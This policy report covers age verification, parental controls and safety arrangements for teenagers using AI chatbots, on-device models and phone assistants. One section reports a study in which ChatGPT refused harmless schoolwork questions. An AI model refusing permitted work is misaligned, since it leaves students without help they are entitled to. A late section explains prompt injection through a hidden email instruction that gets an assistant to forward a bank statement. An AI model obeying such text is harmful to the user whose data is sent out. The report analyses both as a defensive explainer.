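They also worry that laws giving app stores or operating systems a role in checking age could strengthen the control that Apple and Google already have over phones. Bills in New York and Michigan would impose duties on app stores during device setup, before a user could have installed a rival store. California ties the age signal to the operating system's own account, which may create extra steps for customers of a store that uses separate accounts.

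Making developers responsible suits AI assistants because only the developer or model provider can change a chatbot's answers. Developers are less suited to identifying teenagers, since they may lose users by checking carefully. California's rule on knowledge partly solves this problem by preventing developers from claiming they didn't know a user's age, without making the store responsible for what the chatbot does. Utah protects developers who rely in good faith on the store's age data and follow the state's other rules, which gives them less reason to improve on that data.

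EFF opposes all of these mandates. It argues that nobody should have to provide or verify their age to use the internet, because companies can leak or misuse the data and people need to be able to read and speak anonymously. EFF (2026) considers California's act unconstitutional and predicts that operating system vendors will demand identity documents or face scans for fear of penalties, even though the act requires neither.

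The protection for vendors that make a good-faith effort should reduce that pressure. The act requires vendors and stores only to collect and pass on an age range, although EFF also describes it as making them block young people from lawful services. EFF's broader concern about later laws is harder to dismiss. Once every phone has an age field, a legislature could require proof of age or add new uses with a short amendment, and California came close to extending the signal to websites before the act took effect. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after legislators removed that extension and exempted open-source systems.

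### Congress, Brazil and China

Bills in Congress are split the same way. Senator Mike Lee's App Store Accountability Act would apply the app store model nationally. H.R. 8250, the Parents Decide Act, would instead make operating system vendors establish the age of every user. Inside Privacy reported in the summer that the House and Senate still disagreed widely on children's online safety and that it was unclear whether any of the bills would advance.

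Brazil's law on children online, in force since March 2026, places duties on app stores, operating system vendors and developers. Stores and vendors must assess users' ages, offer parental supervision and provide an age signal. Minors need a parent's consent for downloads. Developers whose services could harm children must also maintain their own safeguards, regardless of what the stores and vendors have done. Fines can reach 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation. For a chatbot, this combines the Texas and California designs with the developer responsibility that Winecoff and Cooper want, but more companies handle children's data.

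China coordinates the companies more tightly. In November 2024, its internet regulator issued guidelines for a "minor mode" that links device makers, app stores and apps. A parent turns it on once on the phone, and the store and participating apps then limit hours of use and select content by age. Each company has a different job, unlike in some of the American bills. A chatbot that joined the system could switch to a children's version without running its own age check. But if no parent had turned the mode on, a teenager would still get the adult version unless the chatbot recognized the user's age in another way.

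## Which safety features the system can supply

An age check protects a 14-year-old only if a company acts on the result. Apple and Google can limit the hours she spends on a chatbot, make her ask a parent before she installs it, and blur some of the images she receives. If she tells the chatbot that she wants to die, only the app developer or the model provider can change the reply.

| A parent's worry | What the phone can do | What the chatbot's maker can do |
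|---|---|---|
| She chats until 2 a.m. | Block the app overnight | Lock her account overnight, on every device |
| She has it write her essays | Block the app during school hours | Steer her towards working out the answer |
| She sees sexual images | Blur them, in apps that support this | Refuse to create them |
| She treats it as a boyfriend | Limit her hours | End the role-play and stop using romantic language |
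| She is thinking about suicide | Nothing that depends on what she wrote | Change the reply, give a helpline number, alert a parent |

### What a parent can set on the phone

Apple's controls start with a child account, which Apple requires for children under 13 and offers up to age 18. A parent can choose the child's first apps and approve each later download. In June 2026, Apple previewed several additions for iOS 27. With Ask to Browse, a child needs permission to open a new website in Safari. Time Allowances limit the hours spent on a category of apps, such as games or social media, and suggest limits for the child's age. Daily schedules control which apps the child can open at different times.

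Ask to Browse narrows a gap in the app store laws. A parent who refuses the ChatGPT app can now also refuse its website on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. But the parent gets no request if the child opens the site on a Windows laptop or a friend's phone.

Apple's announcement doesn't describe any control specifically for AI assistants, so a parent would manage ChatGPT much like a game. A Time Allowance might not cover a chatbot that the App Store lists under productivity, but a schedule can cover it by name. Both controls apply to the whole app. Parents have more control over Siri, which they can switch off in the phone's Screen Time settings.

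Communication Safety goes further than the other controls because it examines content. Software on the phone checks pictures in Messages and FaceTime and blurs any nudity it detects, without sending the pictures to Apple. The feature is on by default for under-18s, and in iOS 27 it also covers gore and violence in shared images and videos. However, MacRumors' *UK Wants All iPhones to Block Explicit Images Unless You Prove Age* (2025) reported that teenagers could dismiss the warning and view a blurred picture, while children under 13 had to enter a passcode.

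Apple offers similar image detection to other developers through a tool called SensitiveContentAnalysis. A companion app could use it to check pictures before displaying them. Another tool, PermissionKit, lets an app request a parent's approval for a new contact. Developers decide whether to use these tools, and neither one checks what a chatbot writes.

Google's equivalent is Family Link, which lets parents limit a child's use of the phone and its apps. Google Messages also has warnings for sensitive images. Gemini has its own switch. According to Google, a parent must turn Gemini on before a child under 13 can use it with a supervised account, gets an email when the child first activates it, and can turn it off at any time. The switch applies to the whole assistant, so a parent can use it to control whether a child has Gemini but not how Gemini talks to the child.

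### What the assistant's maker can change

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It applies this version automatically when users give an age in that range or its age prediction places them under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes extra safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. OpenAI's rules for the model also prohibit romantic role-play with teenagers, romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence, and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings or is conscious. The app reminds teenagers to take breaks, and it can redirect those who seem to want a finished assignment to Study Mode, which works through the problem with guiding questions.

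A teenager gets these protections even if no parent is involved, but parents who link their account to the teenager's can control more. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* lists quiet hours, when ChatGPT won't work, and switches for voice, image generation and memory. Memory carries details from one chat into later ones. Apple could block the microphone or close the app at night, but it couldn't switch off memory, which OpenAI keeps on its servers.

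Parents can't read individual conversations. Teenagers can end the link, but OpenAI tells the parent when they do, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

OpenAI alerts a linked parent in a few serious situations, including possible self-harm. When it introduced these alerts in 2025, it said trained staff would review a flagged case before anyone contacted the parent. In July 2026 it added an alert for when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish edition of OpenAI's parental-controls page, explains that this alert isn't meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August.

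California now requires chatbot operators to have a system for preventing suicidal ideation, which could include referring users to a hotline, according to Smalley in *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*.

Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, has gone further than OpenAI in restricting teenagers. It added restrictions and parental controls after lawsuits alleged that its bots had offered inappropriate content, according to Techyes. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters but let them keep other features, such as making videos and stories.

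Google can make either sort of change to Gemini because it writes the assistant's instructions and runs Family Link. Without another company's help, Google could offer parents a setting that changes Gemini's answers.

### Do ChatGPT's parental alerts work?

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested the alerts with a simulated child. They used an AI model to write questions in a child's voice and refined them over repeated attempts. People then typed the questions into ChatGPT from a child account with parental controls on, while the team watched the linked parent's inbox. The questions covered seven risk areas:

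- physical harm
- pornography
- health advice
- invasion of privacy
- fraud
- hate speech
- malware.

No alerts arrived for the last four areas. Alerts for physical harm, pornography and health were intermittent, with physical harm producing the most. ChatGPT itself did better than the alerts, rarely giving an unsuitable answer, and most of its lapses were in health and pornography. It also did better than two older OpenAI models.

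ChatGPT also refused harmless questions, including ones about anatomy homework, history that quoted a slur, and how to avoid being hacked. Parents didn't hear about those refusals either, so they couldn't tell that the controls were interfering with schoolwork.

Ersoz and colleagues want OpenAI to alert parents about more subjects, or at least let families choose them, but it isn't clear that this would be an improvement. A parent who gets an email whenever a teenager asks about malware will probably stop reading the emails, and the teenager may stop asking. The intermittent alerts about physical harm are more worrying because a parent who doesn't get one may assume that nothing is wrong.

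The test has several limits. No real children took part, another OpenAI model did most of the judging, and a missing alert could have been a delayed or undelivered email. The test also predates OpenAI's July and August changes. OpenAI has since begun publishing teenage safety results in the documents that accompany its models, but those measure the model's answers, not whether a parent hears about a crisis. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes.

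OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't give the number of families who have linked accounts. In the study cited earlier, 47% of parents used smartphone parental controls. If linking accounts were equally common, more than half of teenagers would have only the default protections. A company that wants to protect most teenagers therefore has to put its best safety features in the defaults.

### Apple's plan to match abuse images

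Communication Safety began as one of two systems that Apple announced in August 2021. The other would have searched for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people stored in iCloud. Apple (2021) published a technical review of both. The photo search would have worked as follows:

1. Child-safety organizations supply digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A fingerprint still matches if someone resizes or crops the picture. Apple keeps only those that at least two organizations, under different governments, have submitted independently.
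2. Apple puts the encrypted list into the operating system, with the same list on every iPhone in the world.
3. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone compares its fingerprint with the list. Encryption hides the result from the phone, which attaches it to the upload.
4. Apple's servers can read the results only after an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches.
5. Reviewers look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they confirm abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organization.

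The threshold of 30 matches was meant to keep accidental matches from getting an account flagged. In Apple's test, 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches, but Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have just under a 10% chance of even one false match, and 30 would be almost impossible if the errors were independent. Apple calculated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion.

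That calculation doesn't account for a government that wants other material on the list. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, published in October 2021, Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers objected to this kind of scanning. They argued that only policy would keep a scanner limited to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text, voice or video. They noted that Australia, Britain and the EU already had laws that could make companies redirect an existing scanner. They expected governments in more repressive countries to target political activists and LGBTQ+ content.

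They also pointed out that an abusive partner or parent may control the phone's settings, and that most threats to children come from people the children know. Putting the scanner on millions of phones would also give attackers a copy to study, which they couldn't get as easily from a company's server.

Apple addressed some of these concerns. Using a single worldwide list of image fingerprints would prevent it from secretly searching one person's phone for different pictures, and outside auditors could check where the fingerprints came from. But these safeguards would work only as long as Apple could refuse to change the design.

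Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The next year, the head of the child-safety campaign Heat Initiative urged Apple to revive it, arguing that it would have removed millions of abuse images and protected the privacy of the children in them. In its reply, Apple (2023) adopted much of the researchers' argument. It wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could lead to demands to search text and audio for political or religious activity. It added that scanning on other platforms had already caught innocent parents who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

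Apple kept Communication Safety, which warns the person holding the phone and sends nothing to Apple, whereas a detection in the photo search could have led to a report to the authorities. If Communication Safety mistakes a beach photo for a nude, the child sees an unnecessary warning. Apple's original design would also have notified the parents of a child under 13 who chose to view or send a flagged image, but Apple dropped the notifications before release.

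Abelson and colleagues don't accept this as a complete answer. They count a system that only warns the user, or only tells a parent, as another form of the same scanning, and raise the same objections whoever receives the alert. They are right that an update could turn a local warning into a report, but Apple would first have to build a reporting system, which the 2021 plan already included.

### Britain's demand to block nude images

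The British government wants Apple and Google to block nude images for children instead of showing warnings. On 8 June 2026 it gave them three months to stop children taking, sharing or viewing such images on phones and tablets. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, it threatened legislation and fines if they didn't, with criminal liability for executives as a last resort. Apple had already introduced age checks in Britain and turned on safety features for anyone it hadn't confirmed as an adult, but its nudity detection still didn't cover the camera, search or most messaging apps made by other companies.

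The device is a sensible place for this measure. An encrypted messaging service can't see the pictures its users exchange, but the phone handles each picture before encryption and after decryption. The phone also has the camera, which matters because 91% of the reports of online child sexual abuse that the government cites for 2024 included images children had made of themselves, often under pressure.

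In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 September that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including progress towards blocking images instead of blurring them. She considered these inadequate and announced a law. The next day, the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* explained that the law would require phones to block nude images in every app and in the camera. The filter would be on by default, and only an adult who had passed a robust age check could turn it off. The government also plans to require that apps used by children stop them from seeing or sharing nudity.

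Nandy gave no date for the bill and promised to reconsider it if the companies built the protections first. No bill had been reported by early December.

Ministers and the security industry disagree about how hard this is. Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) describes the June demand as asking the companies to build something that doesn't exist. The government points to HarmBlock, the British company SafeToNet's product for blocking nude images on the device. HarmBlock shows that a phone can filter such images, but SafeToNet has an obvious interest in the law, and a filter for every British phone would have to work with thousands of apps.

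A system that blocks nude images would have to classify pictures that nobody has catalogued, which is harder than matching known ones. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports that the companies have raised the problem of holiday photos and pictures sent to a doctor. Users can quickly dismiss a mistaken warning, but a mistaken block could stop a 16-year-old from showing a doctor a rash, and an adult would have to prove their age to get around it.

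The Record reports that the Home Office has promised "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting". That would make the filter much less intrusive than Apple's photo search. But Signal, the encrypted messaging service, calls the filter surveillance technology that would weaken security for everyone, according to Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit*. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considers scanning on the device "the least evil approach" but warns that it creates the infrastructure for scanning messages. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants the government to act quickly.

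### Could the phone monitor chatbot conversations?

A legislature could one day require Apple and Google to do the same with text, for example by building software that reads everything a child types to any chatbot, along with the replies, and reacts to signs of suicide, grooming or planned violence.

Such a monitor would be most useful where the chatbot's maker does nothing. It could cover a companion app whose developer ignores regulators, or keep working when a teenager leaves ChatGPT for a less careful rival after an alert. It could also read conversations that never reach a company's server because the model runs on the phone. It would miss anything the teenager typed on an unmonitored laptop.

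Checks on the phone would add much less for the large assistants. Britain wants phones to check images partly because encrypted messaging services can't. OpenAI can already read what people type to ChatGPT, and it can judge a worrying sentence using larger models and more of the conversation than a phone could.

The safeguards in Apple's photo search also wouldn't carry over to text. There is no list of known suicidal messages to match against, and a monitor that waited for 30 of them would act too late. The monitor would have to interpret each message as it came, and even a low error rate would produce many false alarms, as it does for a model provider's filters. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Europol, the EU's police agency, which searched for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They argue that searching everyone's phone for such words would flag hunters, gun collectors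 and novelists.

Alerting a parent would be riskier than showing a helpline number, even if the alert were accurate. A teenager might ask a chatbot whether he is gay, or how to get away from a violent father, and the alert could go to that father. Apple's 2021 design for Messages warned children before it notified anyone, so they could back out. A monitor could give the same warning, but a suicidal teenager who saw it might stop typing.

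Apple or Google could change what the monitor looks for with an update, and a government could order them to do so. A nudity filter would need a different classifier to detect political speech, but a monitor that already interpreted every sentence might need only a new list of subjects. Apple removed the ICEBlock app within a day of the US government's demand, which is a reason to doubt that it would always refuse. A government could also press OpenAI to search its users' chats, which the company already keeps on its servers. But people who distrust OpenAI can use another chatbot, while a monitor in the operating system would cover every app on their phone.

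Apple and Google could help in a crisis without reading the conversation. The chatbot's maker would detect the danger and send a request to the phone, which would show a local helpline or offer to call someone the teenager had chosen in advance. Apps already use PermissionKit this way to request a parent's approval. Developers could ignore this tool, as they can ignore age signals, unless Apple and Google required companion apps in their stores to use it.

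## When the model runs on the phone

OpenAI can change what ChatGPT tells someone about paracetamol because the question has to reach OpenAI's servers. An on-device model can answer in airplane mode, without sending the question to any company. The model provider then can't filter requests, detect misuse or block users from its servers. Whether another company can do so depends on who supplied the model and how it got onto the phone.

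### What runs on an iPhone

Apple describes five models in the third generation of its Foundation Models, which power Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features. Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request.

A device normally has to hold a whole model in its working memory, and a model with 20 billion parameters would take up too much of it. Apple keeps the full model in the device's storage, which has more room but is slower. A small part of the model processes the request, selects the sections that are likely to help and loads only those into memory. The selection can change while the model generates the answer. This model requires Apple's most capable chips, so owners of other supported devices presumably get only the smaller model.

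The other three models run on Private Cloud Compute. One handles general requests, and another creates and edits images. The most capable handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software, and it runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* reports that software called the System Orchestrator picks a model for each request based on the request's complexity and how much personal context it needs.

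Apple says Private Cloud Compute never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. If so, Apple still sees much less of a request sent to its servers than OpenAI sees of a ChatGPT conversation. Apple can filter the answer automatically, but its staff couldn't review a worrying conversation afterwards, the way OpenAI's staff do before contacting a parent. Some users may choose to share more. In October, MacRumors found a setting in a test version of Apple TV's software that would let Apple collect users' text and audio interactions with Siri.

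### Gemini Nano on Android

Google's small model for phones, Gemini Nano, runs inside AICore, a system service on Android 14 and later. In April, Google (2026) said it was available on more than 140 million devices. That is about 3.5% of the 4 billion devices that F-Droid estimates Google's developer-verification service has reached.

Most people use Gemini Nano without opening a chatbot. Google's *About Android AICore* lists features such as suggested replies, proofreading, summaries of recordings and warnings about scam messages. Developers can also build a chatbot on Gemini Nano, since Google gives them direct access to the model and provides tools for managing longer conversations.

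The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, reached its first phones in July, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (2026). By late August only seven phones supported it: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Google also requires at least 12 GB of memory for the group of features the model supports. A safeguard that depended on Gemini Nano 4 would therefore miss nearly everyone who uses the older versions.

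*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection. Google trains the model to handle unsafe requests. When it adapts the model for a particular app, it includes safety examples relevant to that app. AICore then filters both the request and the answer before the app receives anything. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps no record of either.

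According to jetstream.blog, Google distributes AICore through Google Play, which lets Google replace the model without waiting for app developers. The phone keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails.

Owners can disable AICore on at least some phones, but this doesn't necessarily keep their data on the device. When Android Authority disabled it on a Samsung phone, many features tried to use models in the cloud instead. The tester had also turned on a Samsung setting that allows only local processing, and some image-editing tools then prompted him to turn that setting off.

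### Open-weight models on phones

People can also put an open-weight model on a phone themselves. Google published Gemma 4 in two sizes for Android, one for speed and one for harder tasks. People whose phones don't support AICore can run them in Google's AI Edge Gallery app (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*).

Apple has made this easier for developers too. *What's new in iOS 27* introduces Core AI, Apple's framework for running a developer's own models on Apple devices. According to Magda's *Foundation Models, Year Two* (2026), Apple has also published tools for running open-weight models and has demonstrated them with Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) covers connecting apps to thousands of models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

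Google built Gemini Nano 4 on Gemma 4, so the two models are similar, but it has more control over Gemini Nano 4, mostly because of how each model reaches the phone. When an app uses Gemini Nano 4 through AICore, Google filters the requests and answers and can replace the model. AICore's filters don't apply to a copy of Gemma 4 that someone downloads and runs in another program, and Google can't change that copy.

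### Four arrangements compared

Suppose a 15-year-old writes about hurting herself, and a model on her phone processes the text. She might be using one of the phone's own writing tools or another developer's diary app, which might use the phone's built-in model or include its own. She might also have downloaded an open-weight model to chat with.

| Arrangement | Who sets the filters | Who can see misuse | Who can update or withdraw the model | Who can ban a user |
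|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's or Google's own feature | Apple or Google | Normally nobody but the user | Apple or Google | Apple's terms allow it, but Apple has little evidence of what anyone asked |
| The same model in another developer's app | Apple or Google, with additions by the developer | The developer, if the app sends it reports | Apple or Google | The developer; Apple can also cut off the developer |
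| A developer's own model, supplied with the app | The developer | The developer, if the app sends it reports | The developer, through an update; the system vendor can block the app | The developer, if the app requires an account |
| An open-weight model the user downloads | The model's publisher and the maker of the app that runs it, but the user can change both | Nobody but the user | Nobody, for copies people already have | Nobody |

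Apple's usage terms let it change or disable any part of Apple Intelligence at any time without notice, and end a person's access for breaking the rules. The terms don't distinguish between features that run on the phone and those that run on a server. They list several signs of unreasonable use, including the volume, frequency and complexity of requests. Apple can measure these without reading the requests, so it can more easily catch someone running thousands of automated queries than someone asking a single dangerous question.

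If the diary app uses Apple's model, Apple's filters apply there too. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) advises developers on adding their own protections. Apple's licence agreement requires developers to "maintain reasonable guardrails" to support its acceptable-use requirements, though the clause doesn't define "reasonable". If a developer breaks the agreement, Apple can revoke the certificate that the app needs.

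Apple also decides how far developers can loosen its filters. The on-device model has a more permissive setting for apps that transform users' text, such as by summarizing it. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Foundation Models*, a developer complains that the server model has no equivalent. In the developer's tests, Apple's filters let through harmless text about an artificial reef, then blocked the model's answer as possibly unsafe.

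Changing the filters can affect many apps at once. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer reported that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier were failing Apple's safety checks. The problem began around the release of iOS 26.5, and the app's customers had started to complain. Apple didn't confirm the cause in the thread. If it had tightened the filters, the change would have reached every app that used the model in the same way, without Apple having to persuade each developer. Such a change could also break a useful feature in an app Apple had never examined.

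If the diary app uses its own model, its developer decides how to respond to the girl, and could show a helpline number or do nothing. Apple's agreement requires developers to resubmit an app if they change it, but an app could in principle download a different model after approval without Apple noticing.

Developers see what happens on the phone only if their apps report it, and Apple limits some of those reports. Apps may not send any information off the device about whether Apple's image checker found nudity, gore or graphic violence. A companion app can blur a picture immediately, but its developer can't use the checker's results to list people who repeatedly try to share such images. The rule protects people from secret monitoring, including those whose holiday photos the checker flags by mistake.

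In iOS 27, developers can use Apple's framework to connect their apps to Claude and Gemini as well as Apple's own models, so a model used through the framework may not run on the phone. Claude requests go straight from the app to Anthropic, so Anthropic keeps its usual controls as the model provider, and Apple doesn't see the prompts or responses. Apple's rule about reasonable guardrails still covers the app, because it applies to any model a developer reaches through the framework.

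### Does control move to the operating system vendor?

When a developer switches from a rented model to the phone's built-in one, control largely passes from the model provider to the operating system vendor. The tutoring company that sends pupils' questions to OpenAI pays for each request, while requests to Apple's on-device model are free. In iOS 27, Apple also lets small developers use its server model for free if their apps have had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. If the company switched, OpenAI could no longer filter the pupils' questions or cut the app off. Apple would set the filters and decide when to replace the model.

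Apple wouldn't gain everything OpenAI lost, though. OpenAI can notice when one person asks 50 versions of the same dangerous question, and study the attempts that succeed to improve its filters. On the phone, a filter can refuse all 50 requests without anyone at Apple learning about them. To improve its filters, Apple has to rely on its own testing and on what people choose to report. When the developer complained about iOS 26.5, the reply on Apple's forum recommended sending a report with as much of the transcript as possible.

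When a developer supplies the model, Apple and Google have no more control over the answers than they do in any other company's app.

Many difficult requests will also continue to go to servers. Google says Gemini Nano is limited in the hardware it can run on, what it can do and how much text it can handle, and it lets developers use larger Gemini models in the cloud when a phone can't run the local one. Two people with the same app could therefore have different protections, because a request from an older phone might go to Google's servers while a newer phone answers the same request locally and keeps no record of it.

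Larger models are probably more useful to someone planning a complicated attack, so misuse that needs the most capable models may still happen on servers, where the model provider can see it. But a chatbot doesn't need to be especially capable to play a teenager's boyfriend or agree with her that life is hopeless. For those harms, a small model on the phone could be as dangerous as a large one on a server, and nobody else would know about the conversation.

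Open-weight models are the clearest exception, because nobody can recall copies people already have. People can also remove the developer's built-in safeguards. The remaining control is the publisher's licence, but it was hard to judge how well companies enforced such rules even for models they ran themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their rules, but that little information was available about how they put them into practice.

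Apple could still block an iPhone app that runs open-weight models. That would stop everyone from using the app, including people who only want to translate text privately, and the model files would still work on a computer.

### Who answers for Apple's models?

In a joint statement in January, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be "based on" Gemini. In June, however, Apple described the finished models as custom-built in collaboration with Google. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that Apple used none of the models Google supplies to its own customers.

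MacRumors reports a more specific explanation from Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI. Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them using answers from Google's most advanced Gemini models. In this technique, called distillation, one model is trained on another's answers but doesn't contain the other model. Subramanya compared the fifth model's quality with Google's best but, in the published remarks, didn't explain how Apple had trained it. Apple also says that all the models began from a common foundation, but doesn't specify how much of it came from Google.

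Distillation can pass on mistakes as well as abilities. Suppose Gemini gave bad advice about combining two medicines and Apple's model learned it. Google could correct Gemini on its servers, but the correction wouldn't reach the model on an iPhone. Apple would have to find and fix the mistake in its own model, then send out an update. A regulator that wanted Siri to stop giving the advice would need to go to Apple, even though the mistake had started at Google.

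Google has more influence over the model that runs in its cloud. It could in principle interrupt that service, which would affect Siri's hardest tasks but not the models on the phone. Apple says it extended the privacy protections of Private Cloud Compute to the machines in Google's cloud, so Google shouldn't be able to read people's requests.

The joint statement doesn't mention who is responsible for safety, but in practice Apple has taken on the work. It uses a list of sensitive subjects to guide training, adds separate filtering models for different languages, and has testers try to provoke bad answers, with help from native speakers. Apple can also change the filters and disable the features, so it is the company that can correct a failure, regardless of what it and Google have agreed in private.

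It is harder to tell how well the safeguards work. Apple published detailed comparisons of quality. Human graders, for example, preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answer on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. On safety, Apple reports "significant progress" in its June account but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how often the models miss a suicidal message or refuse a harmless question.

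### An audit of the system's own AI

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) examines what companies' public documents establish about AI built into operating systems. Both authors work at Google, though the study isn't an official company assessment. They argue that running a model locally determines where the computing happens but not what the assistant may do with personal information. An assistant that never contacts a server could still combine a calendar entry with a private email, remember what it inferred and put it in a message to a colleague.

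They audited four components:

- Apple's on-device model, as offered to developers in 2025
- Apple's Private Cloud Compute
- Android's AICore with Gemini Nano
- Microsoft's Recall, which saves pictures of a Windows computer's screen so that the owner can search them later.

For each component, Chung and Badhe defined what they were assessing, collected the company's documents and scored five kinds of protection from 0 to 3. A 0 required evidence that a protection was missing. A broad promise or general control could earn a 1, and a specific design could earn a 2. A 3 required tests showing that the protection worked, including after updates. Chung and Badhe marked a score as undetermined when the documents didn't settle an important point.

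| Component | Limits on the data used | Separation between contexts | Memory and deletion | Actions and transfers to other services | Accountability and user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model (2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| AICore and Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
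| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

These scores measure the documented evidence and don't rank the products by privacy. Private Cloud Compute received a 2 for memory because Apple specifies that the service doesn't keep requests. Recall keeps a great deal but also received a 2, because Microsoft documents what Recall stores and for how long.

The largest gap was that, for all four components, the documents left open whether people would be properly told when the system used another tool or sent information elsewhere. For Apple's and Google's on-device models, the documents also lacked a clear enough commitment on who was accountable or how changes would be reviewed. Even for Private Cloud Compute, which outside researchers can inspect, an independent examination had been completed in only one relevant area, the controls on how Apple sets up its machines.

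Chung and Badhe's jobs at Google are a reason for caution, especially since the second assessor also works there. The two assessors agreed on 19 of 20 scores, but 12 of those were in categories where every component got the same result, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable. They disagreed only over the accountability of AICore, Google's component, which the author had scored 1 and which was changed to undetermined in the final version. That change didn't favour Google, but Chung and Badhe left out Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's private cloud, and acknowledge that this limits comparisons between companies.

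The audit covers privacy and doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. These two goals can conflict. AICore scored 2 for memory because Google specifies that AICore doesn't keep requests or answers. Without those records, Google can't use them to spot misuse. The audit of Apple's on-device model predates iOS 27, so it doesn't cover the 20-billion-parameter model or the connections to Claude and Gemini.

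Chung and Badhe propose tests that would provide stronger evidence. In one, a tester puts one unusual phrase in a work file and another in a private email, then asks the assistant to prepare for a meeting using only the work file. If the private phrase influences the answer, the separation has failed. The tester repeats the test after each major update. They didn't run these tests on any of the products, and their method assumes that the operating system vendor isn't deliberately taking people's data or falsifying the evidence.

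## Assistants that act inside other apps

ChatGPT can tell someone how much paracetamol to take in a day. An assistant that operates the phone could also open a pharmacy's app and order a box. Phones normally sandbox each app, so an assistant needs the operating system's permission to read another app's data or press its buttons. That gives Apple and Google control over what an assistant can do on a phone.

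Both companies also have their own assistants. When Google gives Gemini access that it withholds from ChatGPT, it may be protecting users from an untested product or protecting Gemini from a competitor. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants, but let Google require certification for some of the most sensitive access.

### How an assistant operates a phone

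The most orderly method is a structured command. An app's developer lists tasks the app will perform for an assistant, such as "send a message" or "create a note". If someone asks the assistant to tell Maria that the train is late, the assistant picks the messaging app's command and fills in the recipient and text, and the app sends the message. Android's system for this is called App Functions. The assistant doesn't have to look at the screen, and it can't use a command the developer hasn't offered.

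With screen automation, the assistant uses an app much as a person would, reading the screen, working out where to tap or type, and checking the result before choosing the next step. Android's version, Computer Control, runs the app in a separate virtual window so the owner can do something else in the meantime. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the example of a user who wants to buy everything on a shopping list. The assistant opens and reads the list in the background, then orders each item in the supermarket's app. Neither app's developer has to prepare a command, so this method works with far more apps, but the assistant may also be able to press buttons that no developer meant it to use.

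An assistant can also change the phone's own settings, for example by dimming the display or turning off Bluetooth. Most such changes are harmless, but an assistant that could change every setting might remove a parent's time limits at a child's request.

| Method | Example | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured command | Send a message in a chat app | The user, the operating system vendor, or the app's developer by not offering the command |
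| Screen automation | Order groceries in a supermarket's app | The user, the operating system vendor, or the app's developer if it can detect the automation |
| Change to system settings | Turn on do-not-disturb mode | The user or the operating system vendor |

These permissions matter for safety because outsiders can trick an assistant by hiding instructions in material it will read, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest bank statement. An assistant that can search files and send email might send the statement, while a chatbot with no access to other apps might just write a strange summary.

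A safe design needs both the operating system vendor and the assistant's maker. The operating system can reduce the danger by asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends the email, or by blocking the assistant from some apps. But it may not detect the theft, because forwarding a bank statement to an accountant looks much like forwarding it to a criminal. The assistant's maker has the conversation, so it is better placed to notice that the user asked only for a summary.

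### What Google has to open

The DMA requires Google to give competing services free access to the Android features that its own services use. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which announced a decision on Android interoperability on 16 July, argues that restricted access makes rival assistants less attractive to the 60% of EU users who have an Android device. The decision covers 11 features, and Google may reserve five of them for certified assistants.

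| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open on top of whatever the user is viewing | No |
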